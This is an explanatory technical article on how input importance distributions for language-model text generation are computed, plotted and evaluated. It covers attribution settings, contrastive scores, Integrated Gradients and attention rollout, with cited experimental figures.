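# Input importance distributions for generated text: how they are computed, plotted and judged

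## Importance scores in classification and in text generation

An input importance distribution assigns each piece of a language model's input text a number that estimates how much that piece contributed to the output. People compute these distributions to find out what a model's answer is based on. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives some typical cases. A developer wants to know whether a false statement in a summary came from the source document or from the model's own earlier words. A safety researcher wants to know which part of the input triggered a harmful answer.

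Computing importance scores is generally called feature attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes it as a way to show a user which features mattered to a prediction and by how much. An attribution method assigns one number to each feature, and in text the features are usually tokens. Researchers built most of the well-known methods for classifiers, which produce one output per input. A model that generates text produces a long series of outputs, which changes both the amount of computation and the shape of the result.

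### Tokens and next-token prediction

A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit of a language model's input and output. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer words are split into several. *Inseq*, a software library for attribution (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), gives the example of "Explanation", which may become "Expl" and "anation". *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) examined translation systems that split the surname "Elabdellaoui" into six pieces. Splitting lets a vocabulary of limited size (50,000 items in those systems) cover words that never occurred in training. Each piece also gets its own importance score, so a name split into six tokens has six scores until somebody combines them.

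A generative language model produces text one token at a time. Given a prompt (the starting text), it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This procedure is called autoregressive generation, and the tokens generated so far are called the generated prefix.

Take the prompt "The capital of France is", and suppose that each word is one token. The model answers with "Paris", then a full stop, then a marker that ends the text. With x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ for the three generated tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product of three factors:

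p(y₁, y₂, y₃ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

Each factor is itself a classification, with the whole vocabulary as the set of labels. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) conclude that any attribution method for classifiers can explain the generation of a single token. But a generated text has many tokens, and each has a different input.

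### One distribution or many

A classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative outputs one label for each review, so the attribution method runs once and returns one score per token. The opening figure of *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) compares this case with text generation, using the same toy attribution method for both. It shows a single importance distribution over the input for classification and a different distribution for each predicted token in generation. A model needs n passes to generate n tokens, and the attribution method must produce n distributions to explain them.

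ReAGent is a method for text generation that scores tokens by replacing some of them and measuring the change in the next-token probability. Its figure still illustrates the problem well, but stronger methods are now available. In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared seven methods on the model Qwen3-8B by deleting the tokens each one ranked highest. Two newer methods, FlashTrace and DeltaTrace, did better than ReAGent on all 13 tasks.

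Zhao and Shan's notation is useful for everything that follows. Number all tokens in order, prompt first, as x₁, x₂ and so on. An attribution method eₜ, applied at position t, takes the model, the preceding tokens x₁ to xₜ₋₁ and the token xₜ that needs explaining. It returns the importance distribution

Sₜ = s₁, …, sₜ₋₁

where a higher sᵢ means that token i mattered more for xₜ. There is one score for every token before position t, whether it came from the prompt or from the model.

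In the answer about Paris, the input grows with each generated token. The method scores the 5 prompt tokens to explain "Paris", 6 tokens to explain the full stop, since "Paris" is now part of the input, and 7 to explain the end marker.

| Token to explain | The | capital | of | France | is | Paris | . | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | | | 5 |
| . | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | | 6 |
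| end marker | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ | 7 |

The s₁ in the first row is a different score from the s₁ in the second, because each row explains a different token. Together the rows form an attribution matrix. Every cell in its prompt columns has a score, but the scores in the generated-token columns form a triangle, since a token can influence only what comes after it. For P prompt tokens and Y generated tokens, the matrix holds P × Y + Y(Y − 1)/2 scores, which here is 15 + 3 = 18. A 1,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer gives 624,750 scores, while a classifier with the same prompt would give 1,000.

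Authors orient the matrix differently, so readers have to check the axes before interpreting a plot. Walker and Ewetz give each generated token a row, as above. Sarti and colleagues write the matrix as Aᵢⱼ, with inputs i as rows and generated tokens j as columns.

The triangle of generated tokens can hold much of the importance. Sarti and colleagues asked the model Flan-T5 whether 3 + 3 equals 6. The model answered "yes" and stopped, and the "yes" helped to predict the stop. Nguyen measured the share of such tokens on 120 short factual questions, which the open model OLMoE answered in at most 16 tokens each. On average, the generated prefix received 29% of the total attribution and the question 25%. The prefix tokens are inputs to the next prediction, so their scores are not an error. Whether those scores belong in the explanation depends on what the user wants explained.

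Importance scores are often positive and sum to one, as the word "distribution" suggests. Zhao and Shan rescale their scores to meet these conditions, and Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero and divide each row by its sum. Liang and colleagues keep negative scores, which mark tokens that made the response less likely. Their scores sum to the change in the response's log-probability when the scored tokens are masked. If each row of a growing matrix sums to one, the average score falls as the rows get longer, from 0.2 in a row of five tokens to about 0.14 in a row of seven. The same token can therefore look less important in a later row only because that row has more tokens.

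### Large vocabularies, sampled answers and long inputs

Generated text brings three further difficulties. First, the number of possible outputs is enormous. A sentiment classifier can report a single number for how positive a review is. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) observe in *Usable XAI* that a text generator can express the same judgement in endless ways, such as saying that the reviewer loves the film or that the review is strongly positive. Somebody therefore has to choose the target score, the number the attribution explains.

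Choosing what to measure is difficult even for a single token, because the probabilities are spread over a vocabulary of many thousands. When Zhao and Shan tested explanations by perturbing the input, the probability of the token of interest often dropped to almost nothing, which made it hard to tell good explanations from bad ones. They instead used the Hellinger distance, which measures the difference between two whole probability distributions.

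Second, the answer usually varies from run to run because most systems sample the next token from the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. A temperature setting sharpens or flattens those probabilities, and top-p sampling restricts the draw to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p. If a user removes a word from the prompt and generates again, part of any difference in the answer may come from random sampling rather than the missing word.

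*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines how random sampling affects the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. One attraction of the rule is that the shares add up to the total. The proof relies on the result for each subset of the input appearing in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so that the two cancel. If the software generates a new answer each time, the two results may differ, and the shares are no longer guaranteed to add up. Storing the first result for each subset and reusing it restores the guarantee, though the stored result is still only one of many the model could have produced. Liang and colleagues avoid generating new answers by keeping the original response and measuring how its probability changes when tokens are removed from the prompt.

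Third, inputs are long, and scoring long inputs takes a lot of computation. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* lists input length and the computation needed to run the model among the obstacles to using classifier-era methods such as LIME and SHAP. By Wu and colleagues' count, masking one word at a time takes N runs of the model for an input of N words. Exact SHAP takes on the order of 2 to the power N runs, which is more than a million for 20 words.

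Longer answers also take more computation to explain. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), the computation needed to explain a span grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens in it. When a model reasons at length before answering, its reasoning adds both text to explain and input for everything after it. DeltaTrace's extra memory grows only in proportion to length, but its arithmetic still grows with the square of the length in ordinary attention layers. Walker and Ewetz reduce the computation by scoring sentences instead of tokens.

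### The matrix plot in machine translation

The matrix plot is older than today's text generators. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) describes a system that translated English into French. For each French word, the system computed an attention weight for every position in the English sentence, with the weights summing to one, and used them to combine information from that sentence. The paper shows these weights in a matrix with the English words along the horizontal axis and the French words down the vertical axis. Each cell is shaded from black for zero to white for one.

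Most of the bright cells lay along the diagonal, since English and French largely share a word order. The order reverses when "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne", and there the bright cells matched "zone" with "Area", "économique" with "Economic" and "européenne" with "European". For the "l'" in "l'homme", the system put weight on both "the" and "man". A translator also needs both words, because the French article depends on the noun.

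This early matrix is rectangular rather than triangular because the English sentence has a fixed length, which makes every row equally long. The French words already written influence the next one but receive no weights.

Other papers soon used the same kind of plot. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) has one for English and German, and compares its sharpness with that of the original. Two years later, Koehn and Knowles checked attention against fast-align, a separate program that matches words in a sentence with words in its translation. In five of six language directions, the input word with the most attention matched fast-align's choice 72.5% to 78.0% of the time. From German into English, it matched 14.9% of the time. In the example they plotted, nearly all the attention was one position away from the correct word, although the translations were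 good.

Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation, but they point out that in this type of network the representation at each position carries information from the entire sentence. A weight on a position is therefore not simply a weight on the word there.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A German–English plot of this kind looks wrong, but it shows the weights the network used. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) ask researchers to distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing and understandable it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computed.

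An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a developer trains one model on explanations written by people and uses it to explain another model's decisions. The explanations will sound sensible, but they may not match how the other model made its decisions.

Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon do better because they trust the answers with the nicer-looking maps. The maps are useful even though none of them shows how the model reached its answer. But in a courtroom, a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be worse off than one who sees no explanation.

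Conversely, an odd-looking distribution can carry real information about the model. In Nguyen's measurements, 36% of the attribution went to the fixed formatting tokens that surround a chat message. Much of that share fell on the marker that opens the text, which is an attention sink, meaning a token that receives a lot of attention or attribution without carrying relevant content. Nobody would name that marker as the reason for an answer. Still, when Nguyen removed tokens in the order of their scores, the ranking beat random rankings for 91% of the explained tokens, though beating a random ranking is a low bar.

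An explanation can be plausible without being faithful because people judge it by what they would have used to reach the answer, and the model may have used something else. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since people who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. Comparing scores with the words that annotators marked as important has the same flaw, because it rewards a method for agreeing with people even where the model went wrong by relying on something else. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a follow-up by the same two researchers, treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, because an explanation can persuade people whether or not the model was right.

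Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the computation it describes, so it loses some detail, and anyone who searches hard enough can nearly always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

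## Choosing what the scores should explain

The analyst has to decide what the scores should explain before computing them. Nguyen argues that importance scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until someone states the question they are meant to answer, because each generated token is an output at one step and an input at the next. Nguyen calls that statement an Attribution Contract and divides it into five parts, whose initials spell SCOPE.

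| Part | What it settles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The number to divide among the tokens | Logit, probability or log-probability |
| Conditioning | What to hold fixed | Nothing, or the generated prefix |
| Output | The text to explain | One token, a sentence, the whole answer |
| Process | How the model generates text | Left to right, or by refining a masked text |
| Eligible features | What can receive a score | The prompt, or the prompt and the prefix |

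A logit is the raw number a model gives each vocabulary token before converting those numbers into probabilities. Holding a token fixed means leaving it in the input with its real value and never varying it during attribution. A fixed token still influences the prediction but gets no score.

The choice of model usually determines the process. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion language model refines a whole sequence over many steps and has no "next token". If such a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", an analyst can ask which prompt tokens explain the answer. The analyst can also ask which refinement stage fixed the answer, in which case the scores go to the stages rather than to the prompt tokens. The rest of this section deals with left-to-right models.

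### One translation, three settings

Nguyen's main example is the prompt "Translate to French: 'The dog is black.'", which the model answers with "Le chien est noir." Suppose somebody wants to explain "noir". With x for the prompt, the obvious score is

log p(noir | x, Le chien est)

In the local next-token setting, the method holds nothing fixed and scores both the prompt and the generated prefix. Most of the attribution goes to "Le chien est", which makes sense because those three words greatly narrow what can follow.

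The prompt-conditioned setting uses the same formula but holds "Le chien est" fixed and scores only the prompt. "Black" now gets the highest score. The scores add up to the prompt's contribution given the three French words already generated. They leave out the prompt's influence on those words. Measuring influence that passes through generated tokens requires a separate method.

The span-level setting explains the whole translation, again with the prompt as the only eligible input. The score becomes a sum over the generated tokens:

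log p(Le chien est noir | x) = log p(Le | x) + log p(chien | x, Le) + log p(est | x, Le chien) + log p(noir | x, Le chien est)

A prompt token can now count as important at any of the four steps. For instance, "dog" can matter for "chien" even if it has no effect on "noir".

None of the three maps is more correct than the others. Someone studying how the model keeps its French grammatical needs the local map, and someone checking whether it translated the right word needs the prompt-conditioned one. Nguyen adds that papers often compare attribution methods as rivals even when the methods explain different things. Inseq typically explains one next-token prediction, with the prefix eligible to receive scores, while ContextCite, another attribution tool, explains a whole answer in terms of the sources in the model's context.

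### The self-attribution fallacy

Choosing the wrong setting can mislead an investigation. Nguyen describes a developer whose model has put a false fact into a summary, using a word that appears nowhere in the source document. The developer runs an attribution method on that word, with the source document and the partly written summary as input. The method assigns most of the importance to the words just before it and very little to the source. The developer concludes that the document had nothing to do with the error and that the model produced it from its own earlier words.

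Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy, which means treating attribution to generated tokens as an answer to a question about the prompt. The map is a valid account of the local prediction, but the developer wanted to know which part of the document led to the false word. To find that out, the method has to hold the summary so far fixed and score only the document. The two maps also suggest different repairs. Heavy attribution to the prefix suggests looking at how the model generates text, while a high score within the document identifies a passage that the developer can inspect or rewrite.

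The choice is easy to miss because it can depend on one software setting. For models that process the source and the output separately, such as many translation systems, the `attribute_target` parameter in Inseq sets whether the generated prefix is scored along with the source. Sarti and colleagues recommend including the prefix in most cases, but suggest scoring the source alone for tasks such as matching words with their translations.

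### How much the choices change the ranking

Nguyen tested these choices by changing one part of the contract at a time, using OLMoE and the 120 factual questions from the measurements above. The method was Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, and the score was the logit of each generated token.

In the local next-token setting, the generated prefix received 29% of the importance, the question 25%, and the system prompt, which holds standing instructions to the model, 10%. The rest went to formatting tokens. Treating these scores as an explanation of the answer in terms of the prompt would be the self-attribution fallacy.

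Holding the prefix fixed removed its 29% share and also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, which hiding the prefix in a finished plot cannot do. Nguyen compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, and the share of tokens that two top-five lists have in common.

| Change | Rank correlation | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|
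| Prefix eligible or held fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Logit or log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit or probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability or probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The last three rows are surprising at first, because all three scores describe the same generated token. They differ in how they treat its competitors. The logit of "noir" depends on "noir" alone, whereas its log-probability also depends on the logits of all other vocabulary tokens:

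log p(noir) = z(noir) − log Σ exp z(v)

where z is the logit and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If a prompt word raises the logits of all tokens equally, it gets credit under the logit and none under the log-probability.

The gradient of a probability is the gradient of its logarithm multiplied by the probability. At a single point, switching between the two therefore scales every token's score by the same number, and the tokens keep their order. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients from many points where the probability differs, so the order can change.

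These figures all come from one method and one small model, with short answers. Longer answers or other methods may be more or less sensitive to the choice of score. But a correlation of 0.47 between two scores that many users would treat as interchangeable is a good reason to report which one was used. For a span, log-probability is the practical choice because the values for its tokens add up to the value for the span.

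Importance scores can explain a chosen token's logit, the whole distribution over the next token, or the model's confidence. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) applies one gradient method to all three. Explaining the whole distribution is useful when many continuations would be acceptable. When the model Llama 3.2 translated a difficult phrase from Dante, it spread its probability over several English phrasings, so explaining only one of them would have meant picking a word arbitrarily.

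Confidence is a suitable thing for the scores to explain when a model forecasts numbers. When Llama continued a chaotic series, its confidence depended most on earlier stretches that resembled the latest one. For a random walk, early values had little influence. In tests that removed highly ranked tokens, the scores based on the distribution and on confidence outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

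### Why this token and not another

Even a well-chosen score for a single token can fail to explain why the model chose that token over others. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2 the words "Can you stop the dog from", and it continued with "barking". A standard gradient method rated "from" as the most important word. "From" matters because it requires a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" or "walking" could also follow it.

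Yin and Neubig therefore explain a difference between two tokens. The target is the token the model predicted, and the foil is an alternative it could have predicted. The score is

q(target | x) − q(foil | x)

where q is the model's output for a token, such as its logit. With "crying" as the foil, "dog" becomes important, since dogs bark more than they cry. With "walking" as the foil, the important word is "stop", which suggests that the dog is doing something unwelcome.

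The calculation is easiest to follow for erasure, which removes one input token at a time. The contrastive score of token i is

(q(target | x) − q(target | x without i)) − (q(foil | x) − q(foil | x without i))

Suppose that removing "from" lowers the logits of both "barking" and "crying" by 4. The score for "from" is 4 − 4 = 0, because evidence that supports both tokens equally cancels out. If removing "dog" lowers the logit of "barking" by 3 and that of "crying" by 0.5, the score for "dog" is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.

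Contrast also removes the choice between logits and log-probabilities, which mattered in Nguyen's experiment. The softmax sum over the vocabulary is the same for both tokens, so the difference between their logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities. This does not hold for plain probabilities, which Inseq uses in its built-in contrastive score.

Sometimes the evidence that separates two tokens is in the generated prefix. Yin and Neubig also examined an English–French system translating "You cannot bring your dog here", where "your" could become the formal "votre" or the informal "ton". The ordinary explanation of "votre" highlighted only English words, which carry no information about formality. The contrastive explanation also highlighted "Vous" and "pouvez", the formal French the system had already written. An explanation that excluded the prefix would hide the reason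 for the choice.

To test whether contrast helps people, Yin and Neubig asked ten graduate students in machine learning to predict GPT-2's behaviour. Each saw the start of a sentence and two easily confused words, such as "himself" and "herself", and guessed which one the model preferred. The study covered 20 word pairs and 4,000 guesses. GPT-2 was right in half the cases, so participants could not succeed just by choosing the correct word.

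| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.00% | 62.12% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.62% | 63.88% |
| Erasure | 63.12% | 46.50% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.62% | 64.88% |

The gain in accuracy is small, at 1.5 percentage points in a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and word pairs. Its p-value of 0.050 is right on the usual threshold for significance. Where GPT-2 had picked the wrong word, accuracy never rose above 52.25%, which is close to chance. Contrastive erasure improved the ratings of usefulness far more than it improved the guesses, so the ratings are weak evidence that an explanation conveys what the language model will do.

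Yin and Neubig also checked whether the scores highlighted the word that determines which form is grammatical, such as "teenagers" in "Many teenagers were helping themselves". On average, contrastive scores ranked such words higher than non-contrastive scores did. But when GPT-2 chose the ungrammatical word, neither kind of score was clearly better.

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to failures on standard benchmarks. They look for the first token at which an answer goes wrong and use as the foil the highest-ranked alternative that corrects the answer when substituted. They also require a logit gap of more than 1 between the two tokens, meaning the model favoured the wrong one by odds of at least 2.7 to 1.

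In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and the small model Qwen3-0.6B opened with "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. The foil, the alternative token that the comma was compared with, was "and". The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, and it clearly did in the larger Qwen3-4B but not in the small model. Across the failures studied, masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough on average to stop the model from making its error.

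The method covers only some failures, though. Tan and colleagues found usable pairs for 17.0% of failures on long agent tasks, about 20% on instruction following and on coding, and 40.7% on mathematics. Even in mathematics, a substantial share of errors remained unexplained. One model, calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20, wrote 1.4 and continued with 0 instead of 1. No word in the prompt explains an arithmetic error like this, and many other errors build up over several steps and cannot be traced to a single token.

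### Re-scoring the answer or generating a new one

Many methods change the prompt and measure the effect on the output. The analyst can re-score the original answer, which means computing its probability under the changed prompt, or let the model write a new answer and compare it with the original.

Liang and colleagues define re-scoring precisely. For a stored response y, they choose the set T of positions to explain, which can be the full response or a part of it. The score is

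F(x; y) = Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over the positions t in T

The comparison is between F for the original prompt and F for a reference prompt in which an end-of-text token replaces every token under study. The model reads the same earlier response tokens in both runs.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score one prompt token at a time:

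Aᵢ = log [ p(response | prompt) / p(response | prompt with token i unknown) ]

The method treats a token as unknown by averaging over every vocabulary token that could stand in its position, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each one there. A large positive value means that knowing the token makes this response much more probable.

Both methods measure support for one exact sequence of words. This suits a question such as "Why did the model write this sentence?", but it makes wording count as much as content. Suppose a model wrote "The meeting is now on Friday" but would have written "They moved the meeting to Friday" if the prompt had not included a polite phrase. Re-scoring assigns importance to the polite phrase because removing it makes the original wording less likely, even though both sentences give the same information.

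Re-scoring can also understate the prompt's role late in an answer. Once the answer contains the first piece of a long name, the remaining pieces may be almost certain whatever the prompt contains, so only the first piece's score reflects the prompt's influence.

Analysts can generate a new answer without part of the prompt to test whether the model still conveys the same thing. They then need a measure of similarity between the two answers, and the score depends partly on that measure. Random sampling alone can also change the answer, as can a single different early token that alters the text after it. However, this approach works with commercial models that return only text.

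*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* compares the two approaches. Its re-scoring option averages the log-probability over the answer's tokens, which gives the same ranking as a sum when there is only one answer. The other options measure how similar two texts are, for example with BERTScore, which relies on a language model. The re-scoring option ranked the parts of the prompt clearly differently than the other options did. It also performed well on every evaluation measure, so the paper recommends it whenever log-probabilities are available.

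In their user study, however, significantly more of the 88 machine-learning practitioners thought that BERTScore explained a summary better than log-probability did, and they preferred it. People may well care more about a summary's meaning than its exact words, but their preference doesn't show which scores are more faithful to the model.

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) propose a method for models that return only text, which avoids querying the model for each explanation. They train a separate network on the model's past prompts and answers to judge which prompt sentences fit a chosen output sentence. The result rests on patterns in those answers, and they describe it as observational, not causal.

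Re-scoring also works for text the model never wrote. Inseq accepts any answer the user supplies and explains it token by token, which helps show what would have supported a preferred reply. Sarti and colleagues warn that this has limits when the supplied text is very different from what the model would produce.

This choice also affects how the importance scores should be tested. Nguyen's rule is that a faithfulness test should vary only the eligible tokens and measure the same score that the method explained. If the importance scores explain the original answer, a test that generates new answers does not test that explanation.

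### What the caption must state

A reader cannot recover these choices from the colours of a plot. Tan and colleagues, for instance, leave special tokens out when they set their colour scale, because of attention sinks. The caption should therefore give:

- the model, the prompt and the answer, with the explained token or span marked;
- the score, such as a logit or log-probability, and the foil if there is one;
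- the tokens that could receive a score and those that the method held fixed;
- whether the method re-scored the original answer or generated new ones, and in the second case the sampling settings and the similarity measure;
- the attribution method and the neutral or altered input it used for comparison;
- any tokens left out of the plot or its colour scale, and any rescaling of the scores.

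## Computing importance from gradients and attention

After choosing the target score, the analyst computes how much each token contributed to it. The methods in this section use the model's gradients or attention weights, so they work for models whose weights the analyst can download, but not for commercial services that return only text.

### Gradient norm and input times gradient

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Unlike a word, these numbers can change by small amounts, so the gradient can measure how fast the target score changes with each one. A single backward pass through the network, from the score to the input, computes the gradients for all input tokens.

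This gives every token as many gradient values as its embedding has numbers, so the analyst has to reduce them to one score. The gradient norm takes the length of the gradient vector:

sᵢ = ‖∂f/∂xᵢ‖

where f is the target score and xᵢ is the embedding of token i. A high score means that a small change to the embedding could change f a lot. The norm is never negative, so it cannot separate tokens that support the output from tokens that count against it.

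Input times gradient keeps the sign. It multiplies each number in the embedding by its gradient and adds up the products:

sᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, explain gradient-based importance by comparison with a linear model, where a feature contributes its coefficient times its value. In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the coefficient.

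Both methods take little compute. In one example that Liu and colleagues timed on a workstation graphics card, the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass 0.027 seconds.

Their main weakness is saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a function of one input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods give x a score of zero, although x is the only input and setting it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, when a language model gives a token a probability close to 1, the token's log-probability can hardly rise any further, and the gradients can be tiny even for the word that made the probability so high.

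### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by measuring the gradient at many points instead of one. The analyst chooses a baseline x′, a neutral input such as embeddings filled with zeros. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

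Here F is the target score and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. For text, a token's score is the sum of the scores of its embedding's components. In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the input change of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output.

The function F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), shows how the method divides credit between x₁ and x₂. The points on the path are (α, 3α). At each point, the gradient for x₁ is the value of x₂, and the gradient for x₂ is the value of x₁.

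| | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient along the path | 3α | α | |
| Average gradient | 1.5 | 0.5 | |
| Distance from the baseline | 1 | 3 | |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Input times gradient | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The output rises from 0 to 3, and the Integrated Gradients scores also total 3. Input times gradient gives 6, twice the real change, because it applies the steep gradient at the end of the path to the whole path.

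The match is no accident. Integrated Gradients has a property called completeness:

Σ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The scores add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline, provided F is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. The scores are therefore in the same units as the output. In the example, a score of 1.5 accounts for 1.5 of the 3 points by which the output rose.

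Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. If it takes the gradient at the end of each step, the error in the example is 1/n of the total for n steps, or 5% at 20 steps, 2% at 50 and 0.5% at 200. With a single step and a baseline of zeros, the method reduces to input times gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues give 20 to 300 gradient computations as the usual range.

Completeness fixes the total importance but not how it is divided among the inputs. Suppose F is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with the same baseline and input as before. Because x₁ is smaller along the whole path, Integrated Gradients assigns all the importance to x₁. The Shapley value, which averages over the orders in which the two inputs could be added, assigns one half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". Mathematicians have proved that Integrated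 Gradients is the only method that satisfies certain lists of reasonable requirements, but Sarpong and Commey point out that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the path. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a page of course notes on attribution, lists zero embeddings, padding tokens, average embeddings and random text as options, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically. A zero embedding is convenient, but it doesn't correspond to any word, and neither do most points between it and a real embedding. The baseline can also hold part of the input fixed. In his prompt-conditioned setting, Nguyen set the baseline for the generated prefix to its real embeddings, so the prefix's scores were zero because there was no distance between the two.

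*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* argues that Integrated Gradients can miss influence when the whole path is flat. Its example is max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2), with a baseline of (−1, −1) and an input of (0, 0). The output is 0 all along the path, so both inputs score 0, yet raising x₁ to 2.1 would change the output. The arithmetic is right, but it is debatable whether this is a failure, because the output is the same at both ends and there is no difference to explain. The example does show that a score of zero means "made no difference compared with this baseline", which is a weaker claim than "has no influence".

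### When the scores do not add up

Completeness can fail badly in a mixture-of-experts model. Each expert layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. As the embeddings move from the baseline to their real values, the router may switch experts, which can make the output jump. Gradients don't capture these jumps. For example, a function that is 0 below x = 0.5 and 1 above it has a gradient of zero everywhere except at the jump, so Integrated Gradients assigns x zero importance even when the output changes by 1.

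Nguyen measured the effect on OLMoE with 60 factual questions. The residual is the gap between the sum of the scores and the real change in output, as a percentage of that change. In one condition, the router chose experts again at every step. In the other, the software kept the experts that the router had chosen for the real input, and only the weights for combining them could vary.

| Steps | Median residual, routing recomputed | Median residual, routing frozen |
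|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% | – |
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

A residual above 100% means that the gap is larger than the change the scores are supposed to explain. With recomputed routing, more steps do not reliably reduce the residual. Frozen routing gave a smaller residual on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 of them at 200. Two other mixture-of-experts models behaved similarly in a pilot. A programming error is unlikely to have caused the large residuals, because the same code satisfied completeness almost exactly on a linear model.

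Freezing the routing still left 17%, so routing is not the only source of error. Freezing it also makes the scores leave out any influence a token has by changing which experts the model uses.

An analyst can still use the ranking to find which tokens matter most when the residual is large. In Nguyen's deletion tests, which remove the top-ranked tokens first, scores from this same model beat random rankings for 91% of tokens. In the reverse test, which reveals those tokens first, they did so for 78%. The residual correlated only weakly with these results, with rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.22. But with a residual of 47%, it makes no sense to say that one token supplied 30% of the logit.

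### Averaged attention and rollout

Attention weights look like a ready-made importance distribution. Attention is the part of a language model that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every position a set of weights over the positions it can read. The weights add up to one. Averaging them over all L layers and H heads gives

sᵢ = (1/LH) Σₗ Σₕ aₗₕ(t, i)

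where aₗₕ(t, i) is the weight that head h in layer l puts on position i when the model predicts token t. The model computes the weights anyway, so the scores are almost free.

As in the early translation systems, however, a weight on a position is not only a weight on the word there, because the position also carries information from other words. This mixing increases with every layer. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) demonstrated this with a small six-layer model that had to predict whether a missing verb was singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb must be singular to agree with "key". Abnar and Zuidema compared attention in each layer with the effect on the prediction of replacing each token with a marker for an unknown word.

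| Layer | Correlation for raw attention | Correlation for rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Attention rollout is their remedy. It averages the heads in each layer into one matrix W, whose rows are the positions that read and whose columns are the positions they read from. It then mixes in the identity matrix I, because each position also carries its own content forward unchanged:

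A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Multiplying the attention matrices from the last layer down to the first adds up the weights of every route information could have taken from an input token to the final position.

The high correlation of 0.71 comes from one small model and a simple grammatical task. When Abnar and Zuidema tried a larger model on film reviews, the final-layer correlation with gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. Their second method, attention flow, treats the attention weights as pipe capacities. It did slightly better in some layers, but its computation grows with the fourth power of the input length.

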